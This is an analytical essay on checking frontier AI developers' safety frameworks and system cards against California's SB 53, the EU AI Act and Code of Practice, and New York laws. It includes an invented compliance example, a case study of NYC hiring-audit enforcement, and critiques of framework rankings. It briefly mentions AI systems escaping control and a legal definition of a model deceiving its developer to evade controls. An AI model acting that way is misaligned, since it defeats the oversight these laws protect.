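# Checking AI companies' safety publications against the law and outside tests

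## What is compared: company publications, legal duties and outside tests

Developers of frontier AI, the largest and most capable general-purpose models, publish documents about the severe risks those models may pose, such as help with building a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or a system escaping its developer's control. They began doing so voluntarily, but California has required several of these documents since January 2026, and related duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025. Government institutes and research groups also run their own tests on many of the same models.

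A cross-check compares a company's publications with its legal duties, outside findings, or both. A regulator may do one before deciding whether to go to court. A nonprofit or journalist can attempt one using only public documents, but won't be able to answer some questions that way.

### What companies publish

A safety framework is a policy that a company writes and publishes on how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its current and future models. Most frameworks set thresholds, which means the company names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving a person with basic biology training real help in making a pathogen, describes how it will test for that capability, and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

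A system card, or model card, accompanies a particular model. It gives test results, describes the safeguards around the model, and usually states whether the company thinks the model has reached any of its thresholds. Cards range from a few pages to well over a hundred. The developer writes this document too, typically while preparing the launch.

The company makes its promises in the framework and gives its account of what it did in the card. Much of cross-checking is comparing the two. Because the company writes both, a perfect match shows only that it has described itself consistently.

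### What the law requires

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a finding that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. The act covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

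A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all of this counts as the transparency report.

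Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Plenty of alarming behaviour would not meet the definition of such an incident. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with model weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only where the behaviour materially raises catastrophic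 risk.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes the arrangement as one that trusts companies to design their own risk management and has government bodies verify their claims. The statute provides for the trust more clearly than the verification. SB 53 sets no capability threshold, prescribes no particular safeguard and creates no inspection power of its own. Its strictness depends largely on what each company wrote in its framework. The Attorney General can enforce precise commitments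 but can do little with a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. A developer may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days, so anyone checking a release needs the version in force on the release date.

A checker must also first establish that the law covers the model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, compared nine frontier AI regimes. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* cites outside estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put just three models above the 10^26 threshold for training compute as of May 2026, with around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. SB 53 does not require developers to state training compute in their transparency reports, so an outside checker may have to rely on the company's word about whether the duty applies.

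The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, and the European Commission's AI Office can add models below it or exempt models above it. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model and deals mainly with technical documentation and copyright policy. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable group, to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS notes that the wording is broad and gives no specific compliance measures.

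Those are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how a provider can meet the act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed its chapter on safety and security. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and summarises these laws, a signatory must write a safety framework, implement it and share it with the AI Office. Before putting a covered model on the EU market, it must also send the office a Model Report, which is fuller than a system card. The report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, explains how the company analysed and reduced each systemic risk, includes any work by outside evaluators, and justifies the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. The public may see little of it, since the company must publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Deadlines for reporting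 incidents run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

A company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it then has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes Commission guidelines that suggest a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, and that warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information. Article 55 sets the legal duty for signatories and non-signatories alike. A signatory that misses a measure in the Code has broken a commitment. This is evidence about whether it complies with the act, but someone still has to argue that the broken commitment amounts to a breach of the act. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August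 2026, and it can demand documents and answers.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word but is stricter in places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. By mid-November a new state office had opened registration for large developers and the state's Attorney General had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois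 has passed a similar law that adds compulsory outside audits from 2028. A federal law could still override all of these state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would override state rules on AI-model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026.

Leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before any of these laws applied to frontier models. The signatories, of which CSIS counts 20, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments remain voluntary and no authority enforces them, but outsiders grade companies on them. One public tracker gave Anthropic a B–, which CSIS describes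 as the only relatively good mark. California's SB 53 has since turned part of the promise into law for the largest developers, but it does not require a company to hold back a dangerous model unless the company's own framework says it will.

### Who tests from outside, and how they get access

An outside test is an evaluation of a model by an organization that did not develop it. The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in Britain it is the AI Security Institute. University groups, specialist firms and nonprofits such as METR do similar work. Some testers measure dangerous capabilities, for instance by giving a model a hacking task and recording whether it succeeds. Others test the safeguards by trying to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

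Anyone can test a released model through the ordinary product, within its terms of use, but testing before release needs the developer's cooperation. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements for pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that an executive order of June 2026 left such access voluntary. SB 53 also leaves it voluntary. Its drafters added a duty to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025 but later removed it. A company can therefore comply on this point by truthfully stating that no outsider assessed its model.

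The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to have independent external evaluators test each new covered model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe enough or no suitable evaluator can be found. The Code also covers the quality of access. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should have where the risk calls for it: the model's written reasoning, its internal activations, a version with few or no built-in refusals, and at least twenty business days to work. These conditions greatly affect the result, because a tester who has only the public product and sees it refuse cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has it but is blocked by refusals.

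Even a very good outside test provides evidence mostly about the model. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model, and prompting the model can't show whether that review took place. Checking that requires the company's records or an account from an employee who was there.

### Five questions

Someone cross-checking this material can ask five different questions. These are easy to confuse, but a company can do well on one and fail another.

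| Question | What the checker wants to know | Material that answers it | Can an outsider answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Did the company publish the required document, and on time? | The company's website, archived copies, the release date | Usually in California. For an EU Model Report, generally only the AI Office can |
| Content | Does the document cover what the law says it must? | The document beside the statute or the Code | Yes, if the document is public |
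| Adherence | Did the company do what its document says it does? | The framework beside the system card, then internal records | In part |
| Accuracy | Are the statements in the document true? | The system card beside outside tests, then internal records | In part |
| Completeness | Did the company leave out something it had to report? | Outside findings, incident reports, employees' disclosures | Seldom |

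The penalty clause of SB 53 covers nearly the same categories. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" (presence and content), fails to comply with its own framework (adherence), makes a forbidden false statement (accuracy), or does not report an incident (completeness). An omission from the transparency report can also be a completeness problem, since the act lists what the report must contain.

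Checking presence and content requires little more than reading a company's publications alongside the law. These checks matter least for safety, because a company can publish on time and clearly describe precautions that are inadequate. Adherence is harder to check because the card, which the company wrote, is often the only public evidence of what the company did. The legal test for accuracy is narrower than the everyday one. A claim can be wrong without breaking SB 53 if it was immaterial or if the company believed it on reasonable grounds.

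Completeness is the hardest quality to check because the checker has to find what a publication omits. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so an outsider who learns of an incident from the news cannot look up whether the developer reported it. SB 53 does protect employees in risk-related jobs who take evidence of a violation to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and that may well be its most useful provision for uncovering omissions.

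### An invented example

Suppose a large frontier developer called Alder releases a model in California. The checker has four pieces of text, all invented except the legal duty.

- The duty: SB 53 requires Alder to comply with its own framework.
- The framework: "If a model scores above 60% on our virology test, we will release it only with a filter that blocks at least 95% of the requests in our misuse test set."
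- The system card: "The model scored 71% on our virology test. We have therefore released it with our misuse filter."
- The outside result: a government institute sent the released model 200 harmful biology requests of its own. The filter stopped 164 and let 36 through, a blocking rate of 82%.

Both documents exist, and the company published the card on release day, so there is no problem with presence. The content of this part of the framework is also adequate, since it names a threshold and the safeguard that follows from it.

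Alder reported that the model passed the threshold, so its promise of a 95% filter applied. In the card, Alder confirms that there is a filter but doesn't report how well it works. The two company documents alone therefore provide no evidence that Alder met the 95% condition. Alder may have measured 97% and left the figure out to keep the card short, or it may never have run the test.

The institute's result makes the second kind of explanation more worrying, but it does not settle the matter. Bad luck can't explain the result, because a filter that truly blocked 95% of requests like these would let through about 10 in 200, give or take 3, and this one let through 36. But Alder promised 95% on its own test set, and the institute used different requests, possibly harder ones. So far, the filter has performed well below 95% on an independent set, and Alder's compliance is in doubt.

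Alder's test log from before the release would settle the question. If the log shows 88%, or shows that nobody ran the test, there is strong evidence of a breach. If it shows 97%, Alder complied with its framework, though the public would still have learned that the company's test set is too easy, which is useful to know.

The same facts can bear on accuracy. If the card had said "our filter blocks at least 95% of harmful requests" without mentioning a test set, the institute's 82% would be direct evidence against that claim. Alder would probably answer that it meant its own test set and spoke in good faith, and how believable that was would again depend on the log.

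Outsiders tend to confuse "no evidence of compliance" with "evidence of a breach" when they turn their findings into scores or headlines. A checker who treats every silence as a breach will accuse companies of things they did not do. Treating silence as compliance is no better, because a company could then avoid all findings by publishing less.

An omission is itself a breach when the law requires the document to contain the missing item. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments and the results. If Alder's card had left out the virology score altogether, that would be evidence of a content breach, whatever the log showed. It is less clear whether omitting the blocking rate is a breach. The act also requires a summary of other steps taken to fulfil the framework, and it is debatable whether "we have released it with our misuse filter" is a sufficient summary.

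Alder might reply that it withheld the rate for security reasons. The act permits redactions on that ground, as well as to protect trade secrets, public safety and national security. But the company must describe and justify the redaction in the published version, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

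## New York City's hiring-software law: one check done twice

Many employers use software to score, rank or filter job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires some of them to publish a bias audit of that software. The law is unrelated to frontier AI, but it makes a good first case because a check can start with the simplest of the five questions, which is whether the employer posted the document (presence). Researchers tried to answer that question for several hundred employers in 2023. Two government bodies later reviewed the audits of the same 32 companies and reached very different results.

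### What an employer must post, and who decides

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor mainly calculates what share of each sex and racial group the tool selected, then divides each group's share by the highest share. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

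The city law sets no pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers are not required to take any specific action after a bad result, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the data behind it, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, either on the website, in the job posting, or by post or email. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

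The law's requirements apply only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, a tool does so when the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool. If two employers license the same résumé screener, and one relies on the score alone while the other gives it the same weight as an interview, the law covers only the first. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasons. The vendor that built the tool has no duty under the law.

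### Searching 391 employers' websites

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for audits and notices by 155 Cornell University students in late October and early November 2023. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. They did not apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices sent only to applicants. The researchers then verified the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask what they had missed. Twenty-six replied, and the replies produced two more audits.

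The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices. Some of the employers had no opening in the city at the time, but excluding them changes little, since the 267 with openings accounted for 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices. Only 11 employers had published both documents.

Wright and colleagues rightly decline to read this as a breach rate of about 95%. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. The right-hand column below applies the city's law and rule to each.

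| Why the search found nothing | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit and has chosen not to post it | Yes, if it is using the tool |
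| It sends the notice by email or post | No for the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule demands a "clear and conspicuous" place |

The researchers call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, because they don't know whether the law applied. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly complied, but they don't know how many had to comply.

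Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city. If the 23 are correct, many of the employers that posted no audit may not have needed one, but outsiders have no way to check. Even a posted audit doesn't settle whether the law applies, since one employer published its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

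Some employers may have withheld audits because the results were bad. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have an incentive to withhold bad ratios, which could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, while the researchers calculated that the city's fines could not exceed $547,500 a year. This evidence doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, and the one that removed its report may have stopped using the tool.

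A longer search found more documents but did not remove the difficulty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They ended up with 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The work took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, erasing the old version. The team had to drop one report because it vanished before they had saved a proper copy. Checking whether one employer has an audit posted on a given day takes little work, but doing this for the whole city over time takes a lot.

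Gerchick and colleagues also found a problem that neither a presence check nor a simple content check would catch. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the calculations leave them out. The rule requires the employer only to report their number. But counting these applicants could often move a tool's impact ratio from above 0.8 to below it.

### The same 32 companies, reviewed twice

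The city agency conducted one review, of 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. It took the companies' names from Cornell's research and from the American Civil Liberties Union. The Office of the New York State Comptroller, which audits state and local government, then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Its December 2025 report covered the first two years of enforcement. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives both counts. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that works on such audits.

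The 17 are potential violations, not companies, and one bad audit could account for several of them, so the figure doesn't mean that about half the companies broke the law. All 32 companies had already posted something, so the comparison covers only the content of those postings, not the far larger number of employers that posted nothing. The gap is striking because it arose in the easy part of the job, where the documents were public and both teams could read them.

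Part of the difference in results comes from method. The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for reviewing cases and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. DLA Piper reports that the agency used neither when deciding whether these companies had broken the law.

The agency also lacked expertise. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its commissioner at the time told a City Council committee that the agency was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap when the law passed. The rules gave its staff limited help. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they largely let the auditor decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A reviewer without a checklist or technical training will struggle to say that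 an audit done under such rules is inadequate.

The Comptroller also criticised the agency's reliance on complaints. This reliance helps explain why the agency looked at so few employers, though not why two teams found different things in the same 32 sets of documents. The agency received only two complaints about hiring tools during the audit period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

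Better telephone routing would probably not have changed much, because people can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The journalist Hilke Schellmann pointed out in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that applicants who are rejected, or hear nothing, rarely know whether software was involved.

Sources disagree about whether the agency could act on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the agency no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely used that power. The text of the law doesn't require a complaint before enforcement, which favours the Comptroller's reading.

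In its reply, the agency said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified waiting for complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to consult the technology office, to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents in its investigations. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might look at some of them.

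The agency's claim about widespread non-compliance is weak. It would have seen little evidence of non-compliance however common it was, because most test calls never reached it and it found one problem where the Comptroller found 17. The Comptroller has not shown that non-compliance is widespread either, and because the agency would not commit to following up all 17 problems, we may never know how many were real. The Comptroller's count still looks like the better guide because the agency's reviewers skipped their own procedure.

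WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but none of them is a new review of the 32 companies. In August, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as something that could follow if the agency carried out the recommendations.

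### What carries over to AI developers

Checking whether a frontier developer has posted its safety framework and transparency report under SB 53 should be easier than anything the Cornell students did, because there are only a few large developers and everyone knows who they are. But a checker should save a dated copy of everything on the day of a release, since some of the hiring-software audits were overwritten.

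The differing counts for the same 32 companies are a reason to be careful with any official statement that a review found few problems. Before relying on such a statement, a reader would want to know who did the review, what list of requirements they used, and whether they had technical help. Publishing the list lets a second team repeat the work and find exactly where it disagrees, which is much more useful than publishing only the total.

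It is easier to tell whether SB 53 applies to a company than whether New York's Local Law 144 does. Whether Local Law 144 applies depends on how a hiring manager weighs a score, which may not be recorded anywhere, while SB 53 depends on training compute and revenue, which a company can at least look up. But the same difficulty arises under SB 53 wherever a duty depends on the developer's own judgement. The developer first decides whether an updated model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report, and whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. If no report appears, the developer's website won't show whether it judged correctly that none was due, judged wrongly, or ignored the duty.

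Wright and colleagues would remove most of this discretion by making the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Legislators have generally not done this. Connecticut's 2026 law on hiring tools, which Cunningham and Witt summarise, requires notices but no bias audits. It applies where a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so much the same argument about scope can arise there.

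A more modest fix would be to require a company that considers itself exempt to file a short statement explaining why. A company known to use such a tool would then be in breach if it said nothing, and the regulator would have a specific claim to test if it did file. In New York, the regulator could interview hiring managers and watch them use the software. For an AI developer, it would ask for the training records or the comparison between the old model and the new one.

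## Twelve safety frameworks scored against written criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria they had written, whereas New York's city agency had a checklist for reviewing bias audits but did not use it. They published the reasoning behind all 780 scores, so anyone can look up a score and dispute it. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management.

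Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure how fully and firmly each published document describes certain practices, not how safe the company is or whether it obeys the law. The scoring therefore checks the documents' content, but against criteria that don't come from legislation.

### How a passage becomes a percentage

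The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements trigger safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits. The researchers read only the frameworks. They left out system cards and research papers because those may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a standing commitment.

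Each framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework does not mention the topic, 50% means it covers the topic moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

Criterion 2.1.1.1 is whether the company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every type of risk. Risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Under the checklist, a company could express it as economic damage for cyberattacks or as deaths for biological weapons, but describing a scenario is enough. Three of the twelve results show how the researchers applied this criterion.

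| Company | What its framework offered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each risk area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | 75% |
| xAI | For misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage; nothing for loss of control | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | A "heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined | 10% |

The scores are defensible, but another reader might have reversed the first two. Meta covered every area, but it listed outcomes to prevent without stating how much risk of them it would accept. xAI left out a whole type of risk but gave figures that someone could check.

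The score is then combined with others in several weighted steps. Meta scored 10% and 0% on two companion criteria, which require a tolerance expressed partly or wholly in numbers, so its average for defining a tolerance is 28%. It scored zero for explaining how it set the tolerance, which lowers the figure to 22%. Combining that with its scores for thresholds and safeguard targets gives 27% for risk analysis. Meta scored 23%, 20% and 15% in the other three groups, and its average across all four is 21%.

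Criterion 2.1.1.1 therefore carries only about 2.3% of the total, but it can still change a ranking. Meta finished with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%, an unrounded gap of about 0.7 points. If Meta had scored one step lower on this criterion and Google DeepMind one step higher, the gap would have shifted by about 0.9 points and their order would have reversed. The gap between Anthropic and Cohere is much too large for changes like these to reverse their order.

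One researcher first scored three of the groups of criteria, and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team went back over them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed careless differences. But the reviewers were checking existing scores, so the process does not show how closely two people would agree if they scored the same framework separately. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third.

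Publishing the individual scores also lets readers check the arithmetic, which they could not do from the totals alone. The arithmetic contains at least one error. NVIDIA's three scores for risk indicators are 10%, 0% and 10%, but the results table gives a combined score of 15%. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest component, and the stated weights give 5.5%. Correcting the error would lower NVIDIA's overall score by about half a point and hardly affect the findings.

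### Criteria from other industries

The main objection to the study is that its criteria come from an earlier SaferAI proposal, not from law. That proposal adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could fairly reply that it never promised to manage risk as those industries do and that no statute requires it to.

Stelling and colleagues accept that the benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in a young field. They defend it by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect these frameworks to provide the same kind of assurance as similar documents in other dangerous industries. They also calculate that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

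That figure is a decent but incomplete answer to the complaint that the criteria are unrealistic. A company outside the five leading developers has the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and the researchers concede that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

A practice can be feasible without being legally required, so the 54% figure does not answer the legal objection. California's SB 53 does not require companies to state their risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, for which all twelve scored zero, or to have an executive risk officer, for which the median score was zero. A framework could cover all ten topics in the law and still score 20%, and a far higher score would not guarantee that a framework covers them all.

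The criteria are more useful to a regulator where they measure how firm a commitment is. Under SB 53, a change from "will" to "may" can remove an enforceable duty. Both frameworks that changed during the study became less precise. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations, but by August it had changed the wording to "may notify". Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research by giving an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The next version refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which would be much harder to prove in court. The company may have had good reasons, and its internal practice may not have changed, but outsiders have a less precise commitment to hold it to.

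None of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% for numerical safeguard targets like the 95% filter that the invented company Alder promised. Real companies' promises are usually harder to test than Alder's because they don't include a number.

The scores and the law also give companies opposite incentives. A precise commitment raises a company's score, but under SB 53 it increases the company's exposure to penalties, so its lawyers may well prefer a vaguer commitment and a lower score. The researchers recognise this liability and regard it as the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

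### Using the EU Code as the yardstick

A 2025 mapping by Lily Stelling and a different group of co-authors comes closer to a legal comparison. For each measure in the safety and security part of the EU Code of Practice's third draft, they collected relevant passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures. They gave no scores and said that the mapping did not indicate legal compliance.

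That caution was right, since a passage can be relevant to a measure without satisfying it. If the Code requires independent testing before release, a company's statement that it "may" consult outside experts belongs in the collection but does not meet the requirement. The mapping is better evidence of feasibility than of compliance. If a company says a measure is unworkable, the AI Office can point to others that already describe doing it. Anyone using the mapping now would need to redo the matching against the final Code, which is the version the companies signed.

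The 65 scores don't establish whether a company complies with the Code either. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of its provisions, but they leave aligning the two to future work. A regulator could still use the scores to decide where to look first. No framework scored above 25% on letting outsiders vet its methods for testing capabilities, and all twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But a signatory may have included such commitments in the version it sends to the AI Office, which the public may never see.

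### Why the rankings differ

Two better-known rankings cover many of the same companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators, from safety frameworks to the military use of their models. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best, and each chose how to weight the indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, including training data, energy use and how many people use their products.

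| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, frameworks only | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B– | 2.66 | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 | Middle group |
| Meta | 21% | C– | 1.32 | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 | Middle group (as Google) |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 | 14 out of 100, joint last |

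Meta and Google DeepMind swap places between the first two columns of results, even though SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its indicators and underlying evidence. The institute's experts did their own grading without fixed weights and used evidence up to June 2026, by which time several companies had updated their frameworks. The reversal is not surprising, because the gap in the original study was small. The overall grades differ more because they include safety research, harm to users and governance. They also include matters that no law requires, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

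The transparency index instead measures how much companies disclose. IBM came first by a clear margin with a score of 95, but it is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI assessed. Only one of the index's 100 indicators covers whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, so xAI could publish a middling safety framework and still come last because it disclosed almost nothing else. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, which is little evidence of whether they follow the Code's safety measures.

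Neither index checks compliance. For its latest edition, the Future of Life Institute gave its graders the relevant provisions of the EU Code, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, but only as background. A regulator could start from that list, but the grades do not show whether a company met any particular provision.

### Matching documents to rules automatically

The frameworks study took four researchers and produced more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, a workload that gives a reason to consider automating such work. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to help find companies' disclosures but had people review every item. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCompliance-100K*, automated much more. They split 74 laws and policies into 12,985 "rules" and had an agent running xAI's Grok 4.1 search the web for eight to ten real examples of each. The agent labelled every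 example as violating the rule or complying with it. The resulting dataset has 106,009 cases for testing and improving AI models' judgement about compliance.

The dataset has 1,501 cases for SB 53, which is surprisingly many because the law took effect in January 2026, only about two months before the paper appeared. The number is this high partly because the agent was told to find "closely analogous" examples when no exact match existed.

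One of those cases concerns Mixtral 8x7B, a model the French company Mistral released in late 2023. The entry says Mistral's model cards gave few details about safety testing, and labels this "VIOLATES". The label is wrong for three reasons.

The passage that Mistral supposedly violated is the legislature's finding that voluntary reporting had fallen short. It explains why lawmakers acted and imposes no duty on companies. Hu and colleagues created their rules by following each branch of a law's structure to its end, a method that can turn a statement of purpose into a "rule" as easily as it can a command.

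The date is also wrong. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, almost two years after the release, so the act could not have applied to a model card from 2023 even if it had imposed a real duty.

The law would probably not have covered Mistral or its model anyway. Very few models had passed the act's compute threshold even by May 2026, and Mistral, a start-up founded in 2023, is unlikely to have met the revenue threshold for large developers. Its model card may have disclosed too little, but that is not evidence that the company broke the law.

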